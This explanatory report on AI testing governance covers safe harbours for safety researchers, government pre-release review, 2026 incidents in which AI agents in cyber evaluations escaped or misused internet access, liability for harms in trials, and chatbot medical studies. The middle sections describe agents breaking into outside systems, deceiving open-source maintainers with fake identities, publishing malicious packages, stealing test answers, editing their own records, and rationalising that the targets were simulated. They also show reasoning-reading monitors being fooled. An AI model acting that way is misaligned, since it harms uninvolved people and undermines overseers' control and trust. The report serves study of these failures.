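OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then made the case for safe harbours to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), noting that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a related request for an exemption from section 1201, which would have let researchers bypass protections to study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section had supported the request. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that the main obstacles were account bans and terms of use rather than section 1201, and a copyright exemption can't change those. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

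Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. That definition covers a researcher who checks whether an agent can leak passwords, but it may not cover one who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

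In January, HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can use to authorise tests of their AI systems and protect the testers from legal action. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws. Shared wording saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each company, but it protects them only at companies that have adopted it.

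Company policies remain uneven. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a programme that accepts reports of serious safety and abuse risks even if they involve no security flaw. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules of May 2026 still exclude harmful answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Researchers can report these to a separate email address, but it isn't clear that the safe harbour protects researchers who do. Anthropic also keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that clause two years earlier. It matters in the Cathedral dispute because Anthropic made the accusation and also decides whether its promise applies.

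### Access before release

A safe harbour doesn't help researchers who can't use the model they want to test. Before release, outside evaluators need an invitation from the company, which decides how long they have and what they can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. Longpre and colleagues note that thorough testing often requires more than the model's answers. Evaluators may need to see its internal calculations, compare it with the version that existed before safety training, and know that the company won't change it during testing. Companies rarely provide all this, partly because every extra person with deep access could leak the model.

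Governments now give or withhold permission too. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House calls its pre-release review voluntary, but in June it blocked two of Anthropic's models over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In August officials said they had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Fortune (2026), so outside evaluators can't tell what the reviews cover or how long they should take.

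The UK government's AI Security Institute had usually tested leading models before release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House's reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

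That concern is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in important software, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep out an allied government's testers when the models are about to go on public sale. The administration seems to have reconsidered. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that it had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two newspaper reports were only 17 days apart, but the September models were already public when the first one appeared. Unless a company delays its release to match, even a short hold can use up all the time outside evaluators would have had.

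## What happened when agent tests reached real people?

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents it was testing had tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. A developer refused the code, and the institute found no sign of harm. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which agents had broken into other organisations' systems. None of the people affected had agreed to take part in a test. The agents got onto the internet in different ways, but in every case the testers had no live monitoring that could have stopped them.

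### AISI's test

AISI tests how well AI models can hack by having agents look for a protected piece of data in simulated networks called cyber ranges. In July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an older one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the agents had open internet access because a human attacker would have it too. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, since a filter that stops an agent halfway hides what the model can do.

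Agents began to go beyond the exercise on Saturday 25 July. In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone may propose a change but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

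On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

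Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the total can mislead about how often agents went out of bounds. Still, about one in five Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action.

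People prevented the worst outcomes. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because someone was alert. A busier maintainer might have approved the change, and everyone who used the project could then have installed the code.

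### Why AISI's agents went so far

The exercise was hard, and AISI had made it harder with an error in the instructions. In a number of runs, the error led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, which left it to either give up or break them. The error explains only part of what happened, because some agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

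AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. The need for such instructions had not been clear with earlier models, because developers train their models to behave acceptably. AISI also had not set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. The alert on 28 July came from its general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

AISI had allowed internet access when models were weaker and it judged the risk acceptable. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days before the trouble at AISI began, but did not announce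 this until 30 July. It isn't clear whether AISI knew before then.

AISI could not tell whether or when the agents had recognised that their targets were real. Mistaking a maintainer for a character in the exercise is a different failure from knowingly disregarding a real person. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

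### Three ways onto the internet

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he separated them by how the agents reached the internet. AISI had given its agents access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way online.

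In a test that OpenAI had meant to be sealed, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to their test. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the board in late May. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at one point deleted the board and cancelled the stolen credentials, but the agents built another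 board and carried on.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

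In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so it was online. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into its systems. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

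Anthropic's search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A simple way to give up might have prevented that attack. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because an automated search had already missed one case and Anthropic relied on its own model to read the records this time.

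Similar accidents happened elsewhere. Meta mistakenly connected a model to the internet, and the model exploited a flaw at another company. Hexnode, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case on 4 August and traced it to a misconfigured test environment. But an initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked outsiders during METR's own evaluations.

| Tester | How agents reached outsiders | First known sign | Discovered or disclosed | Known effect |
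|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access given on purpose | 25 July 2026 | Discovered 28 July | Attempts to deceive people, no harm found |
| Anthropic | Sealed tests connected by mistake | January 2026 | Discovered July and August | Break-ins, data taken |
| OpenAI | Agents found a way out | Late May 2026 | Disclosed 21 July | Break-in at Hugging Face |

AISI's test was the only one in which the tester had chosen to allow internet access, and it did the least known damage. This may be luck, because AISI's agents tried hard to do more. But AISI also discovered its problem within days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

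Martin attributed all the incidents to one failure, that nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. This slightly overstates the problem, since AISI's general monitoring raised the alarm and OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign. But these testers had no system that followed the agents' actions as they happened and could block them.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

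Martin's distinction explains how the agents reached outsiders, but not why they attacked. On 30 July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated, and they had apparently acted on that assumption.

By 9 September Anthropic had come to think that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet but kept finding reasons to think otherwise. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided that the year 2026 on the machines' clocks showed that the setting was staged. Anthropic called this reasoning biased and the models' persistence despite possible harm reckless. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed,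 almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. In the AISI case, by contrast, the agent edited its own record when someone challenged it.

### The pauses

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams had worked on the repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's other tests already had detailed network controls, but agents in cyber tests had internet access by default. Staff must now justify giving agents that access and can restrict what they reach.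 Live monitoring can flag or block out-of-bounds actions. AISI also planned extra checks that each exercise can be solved in the intended way.

The pause was still in force on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models, so AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests on them before their release. It continued some other work, and on 28 September it published results from simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Demanding tests had resumed by 2 December, when Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

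Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It doesn't seem to have announced when it resumed them, but at least some testing had restarted by 9 September, when it had run simulated hacking exercises on its newer models. By then it had also added monitors that can block actions in real time, tightened security in its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without filters.

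Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The live monitors reliably caught that kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to also conclude that the internet was simulated. A monitor that judges an agent by its explanations can therefore fail when those explanations are wrong. It would be safer to judge the agent by where it connects and what it sends.

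### Outside reviews

METR's investigation of the OpenAI case appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Jackson and Ford found the limits of that investigation even more alarming than its findings. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks with the option to extend. The agreement gave METR access to a wide range of records and to staff, who could share confidential information. AISI said it also intended to bring in METR. Neither review seems to have appeared by early December, so most of what is known about these two cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests.

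METR published a review of Anthropic's general risk report in October, but it did not cover the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since gained access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own staff. A reviewer with that access could check the company's account against the original records.

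### New guidance for testers

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It says testers should give an agent only the access its task needs, state clearly what is out of bounds and, where possible, limit its connections to approved addresses. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, they should check and strengthen the containment before they restart, then tell the people affected, the government and the public.

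The agencies also want testers to track near misses, meaning events that could easily have led an agent to break its limits but didn't. OpenAI's sighting of the message board in May might have received more attention under such a rule.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance covers riskier tests, in which agents can use networks or passwords, or testers have weakened a model's safeguards. The agency advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to issue passwords that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the agent or on the model's own safeguards. In October, AISI (2026) had likewise written that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model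 behaves as expected.

These measures would probably have stopped most of the incidents. If Anthropic and Irregular had tried to reach the internet from inside the test machines before each exercise, they could have found the open connection in January. AISI's problem is harder to fix with a list of approved addresses, because its agents needed the internet to download tools, and a site that hosts useful tools may also have users an agent can deceive. Testers can copy the tools to their own servers or let agents read a site but not post on it, though either choice makes the test a little less like a real attack.

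OpenAI's case is the hardest to guard against because the agents used a flaw that nobody knew to look for. Checking the setup can't rule out such flaws, so testers also have to notice when agents get through. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies tightened their test environments quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

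### Slower permission or closer watching?

One reading of these incidents is that live tests of agents need stricter and slower approval. AISI seems not to have needed outside approval before it combined open internet access with disabled filters. A hospital would have to persuade an ethics committee to try a risky device. An independent reviewer would probably have asked who was watching the agents and whether the old decision about internet access still made sense for Mythos 5. Asking either question could have prevented the incident.

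But an approval process for live tests would have covered only one of the three main cases. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had no reason to apply because they thought their tests were sealed, yet only in their tests did agents break into other organisations. Time alone would not have helped either, since Anthropic's faulty setup went unnoticed from January to July and the company found it only when it looked.

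The other reading is that the incidents revealed something earlier tests had missed. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggests the problem is hard to fix, since all of them have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought live monitoring should have been in place from the start.

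Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was less surprised. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, adding that talk of agents going rogue can hide the human decisions that gave them the means. Her explanation fits the runs in which AISI's own error left no permitted solution, but it fits less well where the agent had a legitimate way to finish and still deceived people. Part of what was new was the severity of the behaviour, since AISI had already found cheating in its tests and Anthropic had published milder examples of both reckless behaviour and biased reasoning.

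The second reading is right about what people learned from the incidents, but that doesn't excuse how they learned it. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not volunteered to provide evidence about AI. From January to July, Anthropic also learned nothing from the realistic conditions, because nobody read the records. Live monitoring would have served both safety and learning, because it would have protected outsiders and produced the evidence sooner.

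The incidents therefore support requiring extra permission only when a tester gives an agent open internet access and turns its filters off. Before such a test, someone independent of the team should confirm that live monitoring works and that the risk assessment covers the current model. For tests that are supposed to be sealed, checking that they are sealed matters more than getting approval. AISI needed about nine weeks to make its first repairs, but much of that work went into controls it can reuse, so later tests should not need to wait as long.

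## Who is liable when a trial does harm?

A patient injured in an AI pilot may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the trial's sponsor, but usually has to prove that someone was careless or that the software was defective. Germany makes sponsors buy insurance that pays even if nobody was at fault. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules count software as a product, which should make developers easier to sue, though it isn't settled whether the rules cover a product that is still being tested. There is little evidence that liability delays trials much. Liability may do more harm by rewarding developers who skip trials, because injuries in a trial are much easier to trace to the developer than injuries after release.

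### One injury and several possible claims

Suppose a hospital pilots an AI tool that tells emergency nurses how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A man arrives with unusual chest pain. The tool rates him as non-urgent, the nurse accepts the rating, and he waits three hours while having a heart attack that permanently weakens his heart.

His most obvious claim is for negligence, meaning that someone who owed him reasonable care injured him by failing to provide it. Under the Bolam test, English courts ask whether a responsible group of fellow professionals would have acted as the clinician did. That test still applies when a clinician uses AI, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary on new legal guidance, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, expects courts to ask whether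 the clinician used their own judgement, followed the training and heeded the tool's known weaknesses. These questions are harder to answer in a pilot, because few professionals have used the tool and nobody yet knows all its weaknesses.

The man would normally sue the hospital, since an employer is liable for its staff's negligence. NHS trusts also have a duty of care they can't delegate, as Clyde & Co point out, so a trust can't escape a claim just by blaming its supplier. The state-backed scheme that pays such claims covers AI pilots involving the care of NHS patients. But if the nurse and the trust both acted reasonably, the man has no negligence claim for the scheme to pay.

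Clinicians still worry about being blamed. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argued that doctors should not automatically be liable for tools that others built or installed, as eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports.

The man could also sue the developer for negligence, but he would have to show what its engineers did wrong. In a product liability claim, he would not have to show that the developer was careless, but he would have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect injured him. In either kind of claim, the hospital or developer could argue that the heart attack would have done the same damage even if a doctor had seen him at once.

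The hospital and the developer often have a contract with an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. The hospital might pay the man and then recover the money from the developer. In its *medical malpractice insurance half year review 2025*, the law firm Capsticks advises technology companies to make sure their NHS contracts state who pays if a user comes to harm. An indemnity also depends on whether the company that gives it can pay. One supplier in England's chest-imaging programme went bankrupt, and without insurance, its indemnity would have been worth little.

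### Insurance that pays without fault

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating people injured in device trials, through insurance or something equivalent. In Germany, the sponsor's policy must provide at least €500,000 for each participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work, and must pay even if nobody else is liable. Participants claim directly from the insurer and usually have ten years to report an injury, according to *Insurance for Clinical Investigations* by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers.

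This would help the man with the heart attack, because he would not have to show that anyone was careless. But insurers usually cover only financial losses, such as treatment and lost earnings, and they don't pay for a decline in health that would have happened without the trial. The requirement also has exceptions for some studies of products already approved for sale, so if the hospital were testing an approved triage tool, he might have no such policy to claim on.

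American federal rules don't require this kind of insurance. For studies with more than minimal risk, the consent form has to say whether compensation is available, and it may not ask patients to give up their right to sue.

### What Article 60(9) adds

Article 60 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows developers to test high-risk systems, which include emergency triage tools, in real conditions before selling them. Paragraph 9 makes the developer liable for "any damage" the testing causes, under existing EU and national liability law.

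This makes it hard for a developer to argue that official approval of the test relieved it of responsibility. But the paragraph probably gives the injured man no new right to compensation, because it would have no reason to mention other liability law if "any damage" meant that the developer must always pay. He would still have to prove negligence or a defect, depending on the law he relied on.

Article 60 also requires the developer and the hospital to agree in writing on their roles and responsibilities. They could include indemnities in the same agreement, though the article doesn't require it.

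### Does the new directive cover a product on trial?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. A summary by the law firm Wolf Theiss, *stricter product liability rules for the life sciences sector*, says the directive covers AI diagnostic tools and software that advises clinicians.

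The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes him.

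However, a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A trial version is not yet on the market, so this defence depends on what "putting into service" means. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines it as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. The preamble gives medical devices as an example of products that may be used for the first time without being sold. It adds that a publicly funded activity can still be commercial.

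The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001), decided under the previous directive. A Danish hospital pharmacy made a defective fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and it ruined a kidney that a man was about to receive from his brother. The hospitals' owner argued that the fluid had never left its control and that the patient had paid nothing. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated.

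A developer could answer that *Veedfald* was about ordinary treatment, not a trial. The court also suggested that a maker might not be liable if someone used an unfinished product against the maker's wishes. That exception would rarely help a developer that chose to test its product on patients.

Its better argument is that both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation exclude trials from their definitions of putting a product into service. A court might prefer to give the phrase the same meaning in all three laws. But the AI Act limits its exclusion to that act, and lawmakers didn't put a similar one in the directive. So a commercial pilot that affects patients' care probably counts. A university's trial of its own software is less certain, because it may not be a commercial activity.

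Who is liable may also depend on the country, because EU directives take effect through national laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software maker, reports that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Products that went on sale before 9 December stay under the old rules, but a software update that changes a product substantially can bring it under the new ones.

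### Driverless cars

A person hit by a test car has not signed a consent form, so the rules have to make sure that someone can pay. Before testing in California, companies must show that they can cover $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That may not be enough for even one severe injury, since Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to a woman its car dragged in San Francisco.

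Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself, but the company responsible for the car faces penalties. An earlier act requires the car's insurer to compensate victims first and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. A victim has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless.

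These protections apply only to cars the government has authorised. In an ordinary British test, the safety driver remains responsible, and an injured person generally has to prove negligence.

The crash in Tempe shows how much of the blame can fall on a safety driver. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation. Investigators had also blamed Uber's poor supervision, which the driver could not have corrected.

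### AI agents

When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, most of the known victims were companies. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, pointed out after Anthropic's first disclosure that the companies that caused the incidents also held most of the evidence. The firm advises businesses to make their AI suppliers promise to report such incidents, but many possible victims have no contract with the company running the test.

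Even a victim that knows what happened may struggle to sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent enters a system its operator didn't mean it to enter. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, which could prevent a victim from recovering the cost of investigating a break-in. The EU's new directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes damage to data used for work.

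No lawsuit over the incidents seems to have become public by early December 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, there may be little to claim for, because Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm. The companies whose systems were entered have a stronger claim, but they may have settled privately or decided that their losses were too small to justify suing.

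The incidents have revived a European argument about liability. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's negligence caused harm. By October 2026 several members of the European Parliament saw a gap in the law on experiments that hurt outsiders, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing back rules like the directive's. The Commission is also looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but any fines it imposed would not go to the victims.

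### Does liability slow trials down?

Liability could slow a trial because hospitals and developers have to negotiate indemnities and find an insurer. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many weeks this adds to AI trials, and most of the evidence is anecdotal or indirect.

The price of insurance is unlikely to stop many medical trials. German officials estimated a one-off cost of €5,000 to €30,000 per device trial, and the Johner Institute says insurance for small, low-risk studies can cost about €1,500. Germany's health ministry expected compulsory insurance for academic trials to cost the country's states about €525,000 a year, enough to insure 30 trials at the officials' rough average of €17,500.

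Insurance may cause more delay when a trial changes. German sponsors must tell the insurer before they amend the study plan, and they need its consent to keep the same cover. If the AMIE pilot had run in Germany, the Boston team's switch to a faster model partway through might have had to wait for the insurer.

Contracts probably take longer to arrange than insurance. In September 2025 the German government issued standard clauses for clinical-trial contracts in its official law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). This suggests that officials thought the negotiations took too long, but such contracts also cover matters like who may publish the results first, so it is only weak evidence that liability causes the delay.

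The best evidence against liability having a large effect on delay comes from England's chest-imaging programme. Clinicians there worried about liability, but the evaluators attributed most of the delay to purchasing, local approvals and installation. The NHS scheme may have helped, since trusts didn't have to find their own cover for clinical negligence. Hospitals without such a scheme could have more trouble.

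Some insurers are becoming wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion would have to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. But these are not clinical-trial policies, so the exclusions don't show that insurers are refusing to cover trials.

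Industry groups expect the new directive to make matters worse. Citeline's *EU Plans To Extend Product Liability Rules Bad News For Medtech* reports that MedTech Europe, a trade group, warned when the Commission first proposed the directive that wider liability could "needlessly disrupt" innovation. BVMed (2026), which represents German device makers, fears more mass lawsuits and objects to removing the limit on total damages. The directive's drafters predicted instead that clearer rules would encourage companies to introduce AI. Neither prediction is based on a measured effect on trials.

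### The incentive to skip a trial

A developer that runs a trial knows which patients took part, follows them up and keeps records. If the software harms a patient, that patient has a good chance of finding out and proving it. Someone harmed after release may never learn that a trial would have exposed the fault. Developers could therefore face more liability for testing carefully than for not testing.

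Suppose, for example, that a fault injures one user in 1,000, and a trial with 2,000 people would reveal it. The trial injures about two people, both win compensation, and the developer fixes the fault. If the developer skips the trial and releases the software to a million people, it injures about 1,000. If every successful claim costs the same, skipping the trial reduces what the developer pays in compensation only if fewer than two of those 1,000 people (0.2%) win their claims.

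More victims than that would probably succeed with their claims in a hospital, because staff record what happened and can investigate. Far fewer might succeed if the harm came from a chatbot that people use at home. If it tells a man with chest pain to rest and he dies overnight, his family may never read the conversation. The trial itself also costs money. If it costs as much as 20 claims, skipping it saves money whenever fewer than 22 victims (2.2%) succeed.

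A company can also be liable in negligence for not running a trial, if a court finds that a careful company would have run it. The parents of a Californian teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging, among other things, that it had squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. OpenAI denied causing his death. Claimants who make this argument usually have to show that the missing tests would have revealed the danger in time to prevent the harm.

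The new EU directive is tougher on developers in this respect. A company can escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it at the time, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what its own staff knew. The kidney-scan model, for example, failed on a new image format. If its makers had sold it without a silent trial and it had harmed a child, they could hardly have argued that the fault was undiscoverable, since a few dozen new scans would probably have exposed it.

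This rule also gives a company less reason to avoid learning about dangers. In a negligence case, a worrying trial result can become evidence that the company knew of the danger, so its lawyers may prefer not to have one. Under the directive, the company is liable for a defect whether or not it knew about it, and testing gives it a chance to fix the defect before it does harm.

But the directive may not cover every chatbot. It applies to software, including AI systems, but does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product, and a chatbot's maker could argue that bad advice is likewise only information. A claimant could reply that the software generates the advice, so the fault lies in the software, but courts have not yet settled the point.

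Changing who pays would do less to make harm easier to trace. According to the directive's preamble, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks activity logs that the law requires. Extending the logging requirement to consumer health chatbots would preserve evidence for families who suspect that the advice was wrong, but they would first have to know that their relative had asked a chatbot.

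## How well do artificial tests predict results with real users?

Developers would have less need for trials if artificial tests could predict their results. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it suggests that artificial tests are fairly good at measuring what an AI system can work out from complete information, but poor at measuring whether people benefit from using it. In the clearest experiment, chatbots named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the whole case, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Some other systems have done about as well in clinics as earlier tests suggested, mainly where trained staff handled the answers.

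### The Oxford chatbot experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes that experiment, which Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

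The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models. They also ran 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient.

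| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who could search the web, had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do, which is the decision that matters most for safety. Only 43% of all choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

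The models lost some accuracy because users didn't give them all the information they needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

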